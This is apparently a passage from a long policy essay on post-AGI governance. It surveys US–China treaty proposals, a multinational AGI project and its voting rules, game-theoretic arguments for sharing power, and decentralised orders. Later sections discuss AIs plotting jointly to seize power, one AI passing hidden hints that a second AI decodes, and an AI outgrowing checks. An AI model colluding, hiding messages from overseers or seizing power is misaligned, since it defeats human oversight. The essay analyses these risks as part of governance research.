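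The *Blueprint* recommends that mid-sized "bridge powers" build frontier AI together. Countries that managed this would be much harder to treat as observers, but they would also become another competitor for the United States and China to restrain.

Money is supposed to make up for some of this. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and people live on a citizens' dividend tied to the amount of computing power in the economy. The dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. This 64-fold rise in two years is a guess about an economy unlike any that has existed. A treaty could promise foreigners a fixed percentage of AI income, but not a fixed amount. They would also have no power to vote out the two governments making the promise.

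The division of space is even more speculative, and it was moved to an epilogue out of concern that descriptions of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington. People would get claims to resources in space and could sell them, so those who were rich before superintelligence could buy other people's galaxies. The epilogue treats the resulting inequality as tolerable because even the poorest would be very rich by present standards. But if resources can buy longer life, someone with a thousand galaxies might live far longer than someone with one.

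Making the claims impossible to sell, or releasing only some of them at first, would reduce this problem. Russia's experience in the 1990s is a reason to take it seriously. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a small number of owners controlled much of the economy. The epilogue is intended as a sketch, with the expectation that aligned AIs would do most of the work of finding a better answer.

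### Nobody to settle a dispute

The most important criticism of Plan A is that it has no procedure for joint decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an episode set in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Such AI would be very profitable, but regulators approve a model by testing it before release, and the test is worth little if the model can pick up new abilities later. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

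The critic objects that rivals can already do this without an agreement. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, by contrast, is meant to produce different results from a plain contest of strength. Under Plan A the contest would also be more dangerous than it is now, since each side could destroy a growing part of the other's economy. The critic asks whether the plan is for "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

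One of Plan A's authors answered that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better structure if somebody proposed one. He thought public research and mutual deterrence would significantly improve on the status quo even without it. The critic replied that the lack of structure might stop anyone from signing, because a leader in Beijing or Washington would be accepting a concrete danger, that the other side could cripple their country's economy, to reduce a diffuse and uncertain danger from AI.

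The critic seems right that Plan A lacks a procedure for breaking ties. American and Soviet negotiators had no neutral judge either, but their 1972 agreements fixed limits on missiles in advance and led to a standing commission that handled complaints. Under Plan A, the parties would have to renegotiate the most important limit, the height of the capability ceiling, every time it rose. Still, it is hard to say what the procedure should be, because with two main parties almost any rule for breaking ties favours one of them, and neither is likely to let third countries cast the deciding vote.

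China also might not want the deal. The scenario assumes that China is behind and afraid of losing, but the critic puts the American lead at only about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Chinese leaders could understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they fully control, because the deal would expose sensitive research, constrain the military and weaken the Party. The author who replied to the critic conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but said the United States would then have more reason to, since whoever is falling behind gains most from a deal.

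Another objection is that the treaty would threaten privacy, because inspectors would need physical access to the data centres, and by the 2030s almost everything people do would pass through them. Under Plan A, according to the critic, only the equivalent of 100,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) would come with a guarantee that companies keep no record of users' conversations. Another 100 million would have a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none. At those limits, about one chip in a million would offer full privacy. The author replied that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, apart from an indefinite halt, and that Plan A would still work if much more computing were private.

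A commenter on the critique then raised a problem that affects every treaty of this type. For any plan that limits the power of the governments carrying it out, there is a similar plan without the limits, and those governments would prefer it. China and the United States, for example, would prefer Plan A without its privacy rules. The author replied that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that several governments, some of them real democracies, are much less bad than one global dictator. This is true, but it gives citizens no way to hold the governments to the version with limits.

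Rodriguez and Cox report that the team behind Plan A puts the chance of it, or something like it, happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it happened, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He now believes that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so this would slow both. Still, in September 2026 the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* reported that fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting.

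### A company owned by countries

Forethought's project would take almost the opposite approach. Its members would pool their resources to get so far ahead of competitors that the project could slow down at the dangerous moments, rather than hold everybody back. It would pay for training runs three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that AGI would then arrive sooner, and considers the ability to stop and start worth it.

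The draft treaty would set up an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI", after the international consortium formed in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is also essential to making them, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan, China, any other country and large companies could all buy shares.

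Members would agree not to train very large models outside the project without its permission. Countries that stayed out but kept to the same limit and did not attack the members would be "in good standing". They would receive part of the profits, cheap access to the AIs and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The members would exclude all other countries from AI-related trade.

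The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half divided equally and half according to population. The remaining 23% would be for sale. India has nearly a fifth of the world's people, but if every country qualified, it would get about 0.9% without paying, which is about half the average share of a founder other than the United States.

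Members vote in proportion to their shares, so the United States could decide any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, need two thirds of the votes. In Forethought's main proposal, they also need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. With nine founders that means six, so any four of them could block the United States.

The treaty text omits this second condition, and without it the United States might be able to make every decision alone. Companies can buy shares but cannot vote. Suppose that non-voting shares don't count towards the total, and that companies buy 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale. The United States would then hold 52 of the 78 points that carry votes, which is exactly two thirds. It could also pass that threshold at the start, before any of the 23 points were sold. Amending the treaty is one of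 the major decisions, so the United States could also change the rules on its own.

Forethought presumably did not intend this, and warns that many of the specifics are probably wrong. Its main proposal has other protections, including off-switches for all the founders and encrypted AI models that no single country could unlock. But a real treaty would need to state the founders' veto explicitly, because the smaller founders have little other voting power.

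Forethought argues that the American majority is needed to get the United States to join, since the likely alternative is that the United States controls AGI alone. It concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. It also worries that a bureaucracy with many decision-makers might fall behind or make bad decisions, that more partners would mean more chances for spies, and that a monopoly could abuse its power in ways that well-regulated private companies could not. A project without China could also provoke the race or war it was supposed to prevent. Forethought tentatively concludes that an international project is still the best feasible option.

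### When the project becomes the government

A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), considers how the project's board could become a world government. The board would be the obvious body to decide what principles the AGI follows. If the AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project could automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army or disarm other countries without bloodshed. Whoever controlled the board would then control the world, even if the treaty had never mentioned government. The project would be a singleton, in the sense used earlier, but with several owners.

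How much power an AI project would have over other countries depends on how fast AI improves and how much of the improvement happens inside the project. If competitors caught up within months, the project would be little more than an unusually powerful company. Other countries could also threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until they got copies of the AI. A multinational project would be harder to pressure than an American one, because it would already include most of the chip supply chain. So multinational membership would make the project less likely to fall under one country's control, but more likely to dominate the countries outside it.

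Forethought thinks the possibility of world government strengthens the case for a government-led AGI project over a private one, because a company's AGI might obey its chief executive and company law was not designed to restrain political power. The possibility also strengthens the case for involving several governments, since the others can resist if one turns authoritarian.

Forethought would not include every country in the project. It argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies representation by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it only by about ten. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

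The first argument is reasonable if the purpose of representation is to include many different moral views. It is much weaker if people are entitled to a say in who governs them, because leaving out seven billion people would then wrong each of them, whatever the ratio. The survey is also weak evidence of how a government would vote on a board with rules and partners. The more persuasive reason for a small coalition is that the United States would probably refuse to give up so much power to a global democracy.

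The treaty would fix each country's share of the vote in advance instead of tying it to population. After AGI, a country could create digital citizens, or raise children with artificial wombs and robot carers. Under one person, one vote, the country whose population grew fastest could then take over. Giving each country one vote would also be unfair, because about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought acknowledges that fixed voting weights could become badly disproportionate as populations changed.

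For this reason, among others, the arrangement is supposed to be temporary. Under the draft treaty, members must agree on permanent rules within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. They would know much more by then and could ask the AGI for advice. But the United States would already hold most of the votes, and the draft has no rule for what happens if the talks fail. Countries outside the project would be in an even weaker position, because if the board had become a world government, only the board could enforce its promise to respect their sovereignty.

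## Why would rivals share power instead of racing to win it?

Both Plan A and Forethought's project need countries that might win everything to settle for less. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that even a country with a good chance of winning might accept this, for the same reason that people insure their houses. While the race is still on, neither side knows whether it will win, and losing would be terrible. Both may therefore prefer a power-sharing deal, which guarantees each of them part of the future, to a gamble on all or nothing.

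### The sure share and the gamble

In Forethought's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. If they race, one gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both sides agree on the odds, and both value every tenfold increase in resources equally, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Economists call this logarithmic utility, a strong form of diminishing returns.

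If each side values resources by the base-10 logarithm of the amount it holds, winning 10,000 units has a value of 4 and losing, which leaves 1 unit, has a value of 0. At even odds, the race has an average value of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each side should therefore accept any guarantee of more than 100 units over racing. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times that threshold.

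The same calculation works for other odds. If a side has probability p of winning, the race has a value of 4p, which makes it as good as 10^(4p) units for certain. Dividing by the total of 10,000 gives the smallest share that side should accept:

smallest acceptable share = 10,000^(p − 1)

If one side would win the race with probability p, the smallest share it will accept is 10,000^(p − 1). Its rival would win with probability 1 − p, so the rival's smallest acceptable share is 10,000^(−p). A deal is possible when these two shares add up to less than 1, which they do unless one side is almost perfectly certain to win. The first side will accept an even split if 10,000^(p − 1) is at most ½. Taking base-10 logarithms gives p ≤ 1 − 0.301/4, or about 0.92. The same limit applies to the rival's chance of winning, so both sides will accept an even split when p is between about 0.08 and 0.92.

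| US chance of winning | Least the US should accept | Least China should accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 80% | 16% | 0.06% | 84% |
| 90% | 40% | 0.03% | 60% |
| 95% | 63% | 0.02% | 37% |
| 99% | 91% | 0.01% | 9% |

Forethought calls the last column the surplus. When it is large, the model rules out very few splits. If each side is equally likely to win, even a 98 to 2 split would be better for both than racing. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) expects rivals to divide things roughly according to each side's chance of winning, and admits that this amounts to "might makes right".

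*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same argument without the mathematics: a guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence is better than a 20% chance of all of them. In Forethought's example, the guaranteed share is 2,000 units, while the 20% chance is worth only about 6 units. The favourite also gains from sharing, because a guaranteed 80% is 8,000 units, while an 80% chance of everything is worth about 1,600.

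### Early or never

Once one side has won, it has no selfish reason to share. The table shows that the surplus shrinks as it becomes clearer who will win, and Forethought proves that both sides should expect it to shrink even if one of them is already well ahead. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and next year's news is equally likely to raise this to 90% or lower it to 70%. The surplus is 84% of the total now. It would be 60% after the rise and 94% after the fall, for an average of 77%.

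In this model, the leader gains from waiting, though the side that is behind might be tempted to wait for its luck to turn. If the two always split the surplus equally, the United States would get about 58% of everything today, and either 70% or 53% next year. China can offset this by offering the United States better terms now. For example, both sides should prefer 62% for the United States and 38% for China today to the uncertain terms they would get next year.

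The shrinking surplus makes a short delay look more harmful than it is, though. The surplus shrinks mainly because the leader's fallback improves, and a deal next year would still divide all 10,000 units. The two sides lose only because they don't know what the terms will be, and in this example that loss is about 1.5% of the total. The serious danger is that somebody wins the race while they are still negotiating. The deadline in "early or never" is therefore real, but the parties can probably take some months to get the terms right, especially if they might later regret a hasty deal.

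Rivals also have a moral reason to make a deal early. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that if people did not know which position in society they would occupy, they would choose whatever produced the most welfare overall, since each might turn out to be anyone. The philosopher John Rawls, who called this situation a "veil of ignorance", thought they would instead protect whoever ended up worst off. Forethought suggests that countries in an undecided race are behind a partial veil. The terms they agree on now should be good for whichever of them loses, while later terms would mostly reflect who was stronger.

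Something similar applies within a country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that virtually all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could take control, those people will have more reason and more power to resist restrictions.

Uncertainty about facts or morality also allows trades. In another of Forethought's examples, Ava thinks her resources would do a hundred times more good if a certain moral theory were true. She and Ben both give the theory a 10% chance, and each will have 50 units of resources either way. Ben promises Ava all his units if the theory is true, in return for 6 of hers if it is false. His expected holding rises slightly, from 50 units to 50.4, and her expected impact nearly doubles. Two powers with different ideologies could make a similar trade if they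 agreed on who would judge the answer. They would have to make the trade before they knew the answer, because afterwards one of them would be giving resources away for nothing.

### How much depends on diminishing returns

If both sides valued every unit equally, the gain would disappear, because a 50% chance of 10,000 units would be worth 5,000, the same as an even split. Weaker diminishing returns give results in between. If value grew with the square root of resources, the race at even odds would be worth about 2,550 units, and an even split would suit both sides only if neither had more than about a 70% chance of winning.

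However, a deal can still benefit both sides if only one of them is averse to risk. Suppose the United States values every unit equally, China has logarithmic utility, and each is equally likely to win the race. The United States would need at least 5,000 units to accept a deal and China at least 100, which leaves 4,900 to bargain over. The side that is less afraid of losing can hold out for better terms, so both have a reason to pretend they don't mind the risk.

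Some agents would prefer the gamble. Tomasik describes an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. For this agent, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so an even chance of getting everything is better than a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. Logarithmic utility seems reasonable for a government that mainly wants its people to be safe and rich, but not for a movement that wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with its favourite thing.

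Rivals can also have reason to settle because fighting would leave both with losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon imagines two people bargaining over $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each. Any split that gives each person more than $30 is therefore better for both, even if they value every dollar equally. Fearon adds that if both sides dislike risk, some splits are better for both even when fighting is free. Forethought's example relies only on this dislike of risk, so including the losses from a real race would strengthen the case for a deal.

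Racing might also cause a catastrophe that ruins both sides. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would leave nothing for anyone and sharing power would avoid it, even a state that values every unit of what it wins equally would consider a race it had a 50% chance of winning worth only 42.5% of the total. Two evenly matched states would therefore both prefer any split that gave each of them more than that.

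In one model, a state's best choice depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be and on how far ahead one rival is. If both states fear catastrophe enough, each will pause whatever the other does. If they fear it somewhat less, each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause. A state that is behind may race while the leader pauses, because it sees a chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues find that the two states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, which is also when Forethought's surplus is largest. The results are compatible because Forethought works out what a deal would be worth if both sides kept it, while Roussel and colleagues work out what each state would do if nothing bound it. The argument for sharing power therefore depends heavily on enforcement, since near parity a binding deal is very valuable but a promise to pause is very tempting to break.

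*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms and suggests that its results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the most capable AI gets ahead of safety research. Both firms race if the danger is low and hold back without any agreement if it is high. In between, either racing or restraint can sustain itself. Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The model is about slowing down, which is easier to agree on than dividing the future, but fear of disaster could support both.

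### When both sides expect to win

Forethought assumes that the rivals agree on the odds. If American leaders instead put their chance of winning at 80% and Chinese leaders put theirs at 60%, the estimates would add up to 140%. No split could then satisfy both sides if they valued every unit of resources equally and racing cost nothing. With logarithmic utility, where each extra unit is worth less than the last, the Americans would need only about 16% of the total and the Chinese about 2.5%, so a deal would still be easy to find. If both sides were equally optimistic, a deal would be possible until each thought it had more than about a 92% chance. At 95%, each would demand 63% of the total.

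That much room for overconfidence depends on using logarithms. With square roots, equally optimistic rivals can't reach a deal once each puts its chance of winning above about 70%, and leaders who believe their own public claims could easily be that confident.

Fearon argues that rivals who could in principle compare their evidence until they agreed often don't, because each side knows things the other does not and has a reason to misrepresent them to get better terms. This makes a claim to be ahead hard to believe. Proving it could also hurt the side that is ahead, because an AI company that showed a rival its new training method would be giving the method away.

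Slantchev and Tarar show in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* how a country's uncertainty about its rival's strength can lead to a fight even when a deal exists that both sides would prefer. A generous offer would satisfy a strong or a weak rival, but a stingy offer would satisfy only a weak one. Suppose a strong rival would win 70% of the time and a weak one 40%, and each side would lose a tenth of the prize's value by fighting. The country then does best with the stingy offer unless it thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to be strong. At 50%, it will accept an even chance of war in the hope of giving up less.

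Two other political scientists, Fey and Ramsay, argue that in many models mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. Slantchev and Tarar reply that Fey and Ramsay's models let one country impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. That would be an odd assumption for an AI race, since a country cannot make its rival stop just by offering to negotiate.

Disagreement about whose values are right could also make a deal easier. One reader, replying to a forum summary by Forethought and finm (2026), *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, proposed that the United States and China build a single superintelligence and teach it morality from both Western and Chinese texts. Each government presumably thinks that honest reflection would vindicate its own values, so each might expect to get most of what it wanted. The proposal is clever, but a government that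 was less confident than it sounded would not sign. Another reader answered that two countries able to cooperate that closely should agree on a temporary ban instead, much as MIRI proposes.

### Leaders who want to win

A leader may also care about being ahead for its own sake. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI arms race by measuring a country's security as its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability. By this measure, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure as long as its rival continues. The formula also removes Forethought's surplus. When two countries divide a fixed total, one country's gain is the other's loss, so the measure rises in a straight line with a country's share, and a guaranteed half is no better than an even chance of getting everything.

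If leaders' utility is logarithmic but depends only on the ratio between what the two countries have, they have no reason to prefer an even split to an even chance of winning or losing. Winning by 10,000 to 1 is as good as losing by 1 to 10,000 is bad, so the gamble is worth the same as the split. The split is worth more if leaders also care somewhat about how much they have in absolute terms.

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* offers some hope that rivals will share power, because superintelligence could make total resources so much larger. Suppose two rivals with logarithmic utility each hold half of today's resources. A fair deal would keep the split even as the total grows, but one rival is considering an attempt to take 90% of the larger total. If the attempt fails, that rival will have only what it has today. If the total grows by half, the attempt is worth making as long as the chance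 of failure is below about 59%. If the total grows a thousandfold, the chance of failure must be below about 8%, because the rival would lose a much larger gain by failing. The article concedes that the argument is weaker for people who value power over others, since growth does not give everybody more of that.

Fearon compares leaders who like all-or-nothing gambles to compulsive gamblers, and doubts that there have been many, with Hitler as a possible exception. But a leader does not need to enjoy risk to reject a deal that is good for the country. If sharing power would force the leader out of office and racing might not, the leader's risks differ from the country's.

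Being first may also be hard to divide. The Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and Fearon remarks that probably nobody thought of having the two candidates take turns. He thinks rivals can usually get around such problems with money or concessions on other issues. Tomasik warns that offering people money for something they hold sacred can make them less willing to compromise, although they may trade it for something else they hold sacred. A government that believes it is destined to lead the world might not want to share that role, even though galaxies are easy to divide.

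### Everyone who is not in the race

Forethought's basic case for early deals is that everyone who signs expects to benefit and "nobody else is hurt", but the second claim is doubtful. In 1494 Spain and Portugal avoided a conflict by dividing newly discovered lands between them in the Treaty of Tordesillas, and the people who already lived there had no say. A race between two powers at least gives other countries a chance to play one against the other, whereas two powers that have agreed to share control have less need for allies.

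The veil of ignorance does not protect countries that have no chance of winning. American and Chinese negotiators might each worry about losing, but neither has to worry about ending up in Bolivia's position. In Forethought's example, a country like Bolivia would have to accept anything better than the loser's single unit, one ten-thousandth of the total.

The two contenders could include everyone else while giving up little. If they set aside a tenth of the future for the rest of the world, each would still get 4,500 units, compared with 100 from an even race. Forethought mentions that they could spend part of the surplus on public goods, but the bargaining argument gives them no selfish reason to do so. Countries that supply something the contenders need, as the Netherlands does with its chipmaking machines, could demand a share in return for their help. They, too, would do best to ask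 early, before AI can design and build what they supply.

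## How would a decentralised order work without a central authority?

The deals in the previous sections all have a few governments at the centre, and everyone else takes what those governments offer. Other writers have proposed an order without a centre, in which people, AIs and communities would make many smaller, overlapping arrangements and no single agreement would bind everyone. They would keep the peace by trading with one another, by leaving arrangements they disliked, and by joining forces against anyone who attacked. But somebody usually has to protect the right to leave, or decide who attacked whom, and a body that could do this for the whole world would resemble a government.

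### Groups that anyone can join or leave

*A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) describes the loosest arrangement. Its members are any entities with some autonomy, intentions and identity, which could include humans, cyborgs, AIs, companies or cities. They form groups around shared worldviews, and these groups replace nation states. Members can easily join and leave groups, and most belong to several at once. Someone who thinks it is worth sending astronauts to Mars puts in her own money or labour and looks for others who agree, instead of lobbying a government for tax money.

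Each group makes rules for its own members. The only rules between groups are for coordination, from which Veitas and Weinbaum explicitly exclude goals such as protecting the weak from the powerful. Groups that disagree can negotiate or ignore each other. If an organisation collapses, overlapping organisations take over its work.

Advocates of a decentralised order model it on open-source software, which programmers write and share without a common boss. Eight programmers started the Apache web server software in 1995, and by 2013 it ran on about half of the world's web servers. Apache shows that people can produce something valuable without a hierarchy, but it is weak evidence that they can manage without a state. A programmer who dislikes the direction of a project can copy the code and start a rival version, which nobody can do with a river or a power station. And if a company breaks the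 terms of the code's licence, the programmers can sue it in an ordinary court.

Veitas and Weinbaum also argue that central control makes a complex world fragile. When a government misjudges the world, everyone under it suffers, whereas one of many separate groups can fail without harming the rest. Evolution works this way, since most species die out with little harm to life as a whole and the successful ones multiply. They compare their strategy to a lost ship that sends small boats off in every direction. One of the boats will probably find land, though many may never come back. This strategy is sensible for society as a whole, but people in the individual groups might want some protection. Some failures would also spread beyond the group where they began. Veitas and Weinbaum point out that one person with modest means can develop a lethal biological agent.

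They do not explain what would happen to an aggressor, because they expect abundance to remove the motive for aggression. Food, energy and safety would become so plentiful that "aggressive competition will not make economic or political sense anymore". People would then make choices mainly to express themselves, as they began to do with clothes once keeping warm was easy. But people also use clothes to show status, and status stays scarce however rich everyone gets.

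Abundance might not last among minds that can copy themselves. If resources grew ten-thousandfold while a population of digital minds doubled every month, each mind would be back to its original share after about 13 months. To prevent this, somebody would have to limit copying in every group.

Veitas and Weinbaum say their order requires a common platform that everyone would use to communicate and that would keep the system working and resources plentiful. They don't say who would run it. Whoever did could cut a group off from energy or computing, and so would most likely become a central authority.

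### Property and contracts for AIs

*Gaming the Future*, a Foresight Institute book by Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann, describes civilisation as a superintelligence that already exists. Civilisation solves problems that no individual could because specialists can make requests of one another, and it mostly serves human interests because people mostly agree to deals that benefit them. The book therefore proposes adding AIs to this system instead of replacing it with a single AI.

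Humans, institutions and AIs could each own things, make contracts and sell services. Nobody would need to settle what an AI ought to want, because an AI that wants resources would not be a problem as long as it could get them only by offering others something in return. Salib and Goldstein (2026) similarly argue that the law should let AIs make contracts and hold property, as corporations do, though whether AIs would respect human property is a separate question.

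The book models a good rule-maker on an idea from computer security, the microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can do. In a microkernel called seL4, a program can use a piece of memory or a device only if it has received a specific permission. A hacker who takes over one program therefore gets only that program's few permissions. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a later post from the same institute, explains that there are mathematical proofs that seL4 keeps programs apart in this way. If the proofs cover everything that matters, even a very clever attacker can't get around these limits.

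A kernel is still a central authority, because every program has to go through it. People can tolerate it because it is tiny, it treats all programs by the same rules, and anyone can check those rules. A society run in a similar way would still need someone to install the kernel, decide who owns what at the start, and replace the kernel if it contained a mistake. The proofs also don't cover physical attacks on the data centre. For physical threats, the book proposes many watchers who watch each other.

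The book's example of a contract is a deal between Alice and Bob, who each have an AI agent whose code the other can read. Alice's agent will hand over her work if Bob delivers his by Friday, and Bob's agent will release his work within an hour of receiving hers. Taken literally, each agent waits for the other to go first, so neither delivers anything. Research by Andrew Critch and colleagues, which the book mentions, suggests having each agent deliver whenever it can prove from the other's code that the other will deliver too. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that both agents can find such a proof, so both deliver. A simpler solution is to give both pieces of work to someone who swaps them, but then Alice and Bob depend on a third party.

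Real contracts also leave gaps, which people fill with shared customs. People refuse to deal with anyone known for breaking agreements, which settles many disputes without a court. This works partly because people feel shame and are bad at hiding their intentions. One concern in the book is that AIs may not feel shame and may be better at hiding their intentions.

### Keeping any one member from growing too strong

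In *Gaming the Future*, an aggressor has to face everyone else. Each member is a small part of the whole and gains from the common rules, so each has a reason to defend them. The authors admit that this breaks down if one member becomes nearly as large as the rest of the world. In practice it could break down sooner. Suppose the aggressor has a share s of everyone's total strength, and a fraction q of the remaining strength comes to the victim's defence. The defenders are stronger only if

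s < q(1 − s), which means s < q / (1 + q)

If everyone else helps to resist an attacker, the order is safe until the attacker has half of the total strength. The limit falls to a third if half of the others help, and to about 9% if only a tenth of them do. This assumes that attack and defence are equally easy.

An AI could become too powerful for the others to stop just by being better at business. Rules that forbid only force and fraud give nobody grounds to intervene earlier, and by the time the AI uses force, stopping it may be impossible. A voluntary order therefore seems to need a limit on size, and someone who can break up a member that exceeds it, even if that member has harmed nobody.

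Having many AIs also makes it more likely that one of them is dangerous. If ten independently built AIs are each 90% likely to be trustworthy, there is a 65% chance that at least one is not. A reader of *Multipolar AI is Underrated* made this point, but added that humans too weak to defeat either of two superintelligences could still decide a fight between them by choosing a side. This would give humans some influence, but only if the two were evenly matched and wanted to fight.

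David Brin, a science-fiction writer, has thought about how to keep AIs both separate and small. Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, suggests three sets of incentives:

- **Individuality.** AIs would gain from having distinct identities, because an AI that is a formless system or a company's tool cannot be a real rival to another.
- **Informing.** AIs would earn memory and processing power by exposing the faults of their rivals.
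- **Splitting.** An AI that had grown and behaved well would get to reproduce by dividing into smaller AIs, so that competition stayed fair.

The idea that powerful minds could police each other is not new. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* credits it to Hans Moravec's book of the same name, and imagines humans looking up at a great variety of superior minds that argue vigorously but politely. Brin (2026) calls mutual accountability "the only method that ever tamed human predators", and his examples include markets, science, courts and sports. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin adds that the minds should differ in type and design. If one AI were split in two, the halves might share its goals and so not check each other, like two loyal brothers who each run half of a company.

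The rewards for informers would have to be very large. Suppose ten AIs consider seizing power together and dividing the world equally, and they give the plot a 5% chance of success. If each AI values resources in proportion to their amount, joining the plot is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 0.5% of the world's resources. The reward for informing would have to exceed that, unless failed plotters faced serious punishment or the AIs cared less about extra resources once they had plenty.

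The AIs might also conspire through messages whose meaning humans miss. *Gaming the Future* describes an experiment in which researchers gave an AI negative inside information about Microsoft and told it not to reveal it, but let it discuss the weather. When asked about investing in Microsoft, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon. A human would probably have missed the hint, but a second AI understood it and changed its investment advice.

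Brin agreed completely when a reader told him that competitive games need rules and referees. A review of his latest book, which Brin (2026) posted on his blog, describes "disputation arenas", formal contests for testing what AIs claim and how they behave. In an interview with Techstrong TV, *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), Brin called for every AI agent to have a unique digital licence.

Somebody has to issue the licences, pay the informers, rule on their accusations and decide when an AI is big enough to split. This requires a good deal of central authority, but one body does not have to hold all of it. The body that issues licences could be separate from the courts, just as a country's judges do not run its central bank. But a separate court is only useful if the AIs obey it. Brin accepts that some will cheat, and hopes that wiser AIs will see the value of fair competition and invent better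 ways to protect it.

### The right to leave

An alternative to watching the powerful is to make sure people can get away from them. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, based a theory of utopia on this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asks you to imagine that you can create any world you like and fill it with people, but that everyone in it can leave for a world of their own invention. You could not keep slaves, because they would leave, or underpay anyone, because somebody else's world would offer them more. The only worlds to last would be those that nobody wanted to leave.

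Real people cannot invent worlds, so Nozick instead proposes many communities that people are free to join and leave. A community can be as strict or strange as its members accept, but nobody may impose their favourite utopia on everyone else. A minimal state above the communities protects people from force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. It can also settle conflicts between communities and protect a member's right to leave.

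In this argument, people are treated well because other communities want them, so it offers little protection to someone whom no community wants. If AIs could do every job better and more cheaply, a human without property might be free to leave any community but unable to find another that would accept them.

*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) reworks Nozick's framework for a world with advanced AI. The outcome depends on whether communities can keep their cultures alive and how easily people and ideas can cross the borders between them.

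| | Borders hard to cross | Borders easy to cross |
|---|---|---|
| **Cultures last** | Communities trap their members | Many communities, with free movement between them |
| **Cultures fade** | Stagnation everywhere | One culture takes over |

A single culture could take over by force if one state won the AI race and imposed its way of life. It could also take over because AI made its ideas extremely catchy, or because everyone freely chose the same attractive vision and never found out what other ways of life might have offered.

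Communities could end up trapping their members by trying to protect them from AI-written propaganda. A government that fears propaganda tailored to each citizen's weaknesses has a good reason to filter what comes in, and AI would let it filter everything. Visitors carry ideas too, so it might also close the border. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote the passage on this problem for Ramsahoye's article, thinks there may be a safe middle course if defences can be selective, but regards this as an open question. A selective filter would have to stop manipulation but let criticism through, and the people who run it would often prefer to treat criticism as manipulation.

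Ramsahoye proposes a democratic world federation that would guarantee free movement and the right to found new communities. That right is hard to exercise today because existing states own nearly all the land. AIs representing the different cultures might meet in a kind of parliament to work out compromises. If a community trapped its members, the federation could intervene non-violently.

The federation would also have to restrain cultures that try to spread everywhere. If defences against them failed, Ramsahoye would exclude them from the system, or possibly even eliminate them. Some body would then have to decide which cultures are too expansionist to exist, and its membership would matter to every missionary religion. That body would be a central authority, and a much more powerful one than Nozick's minimal state.

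### How a protector might arise

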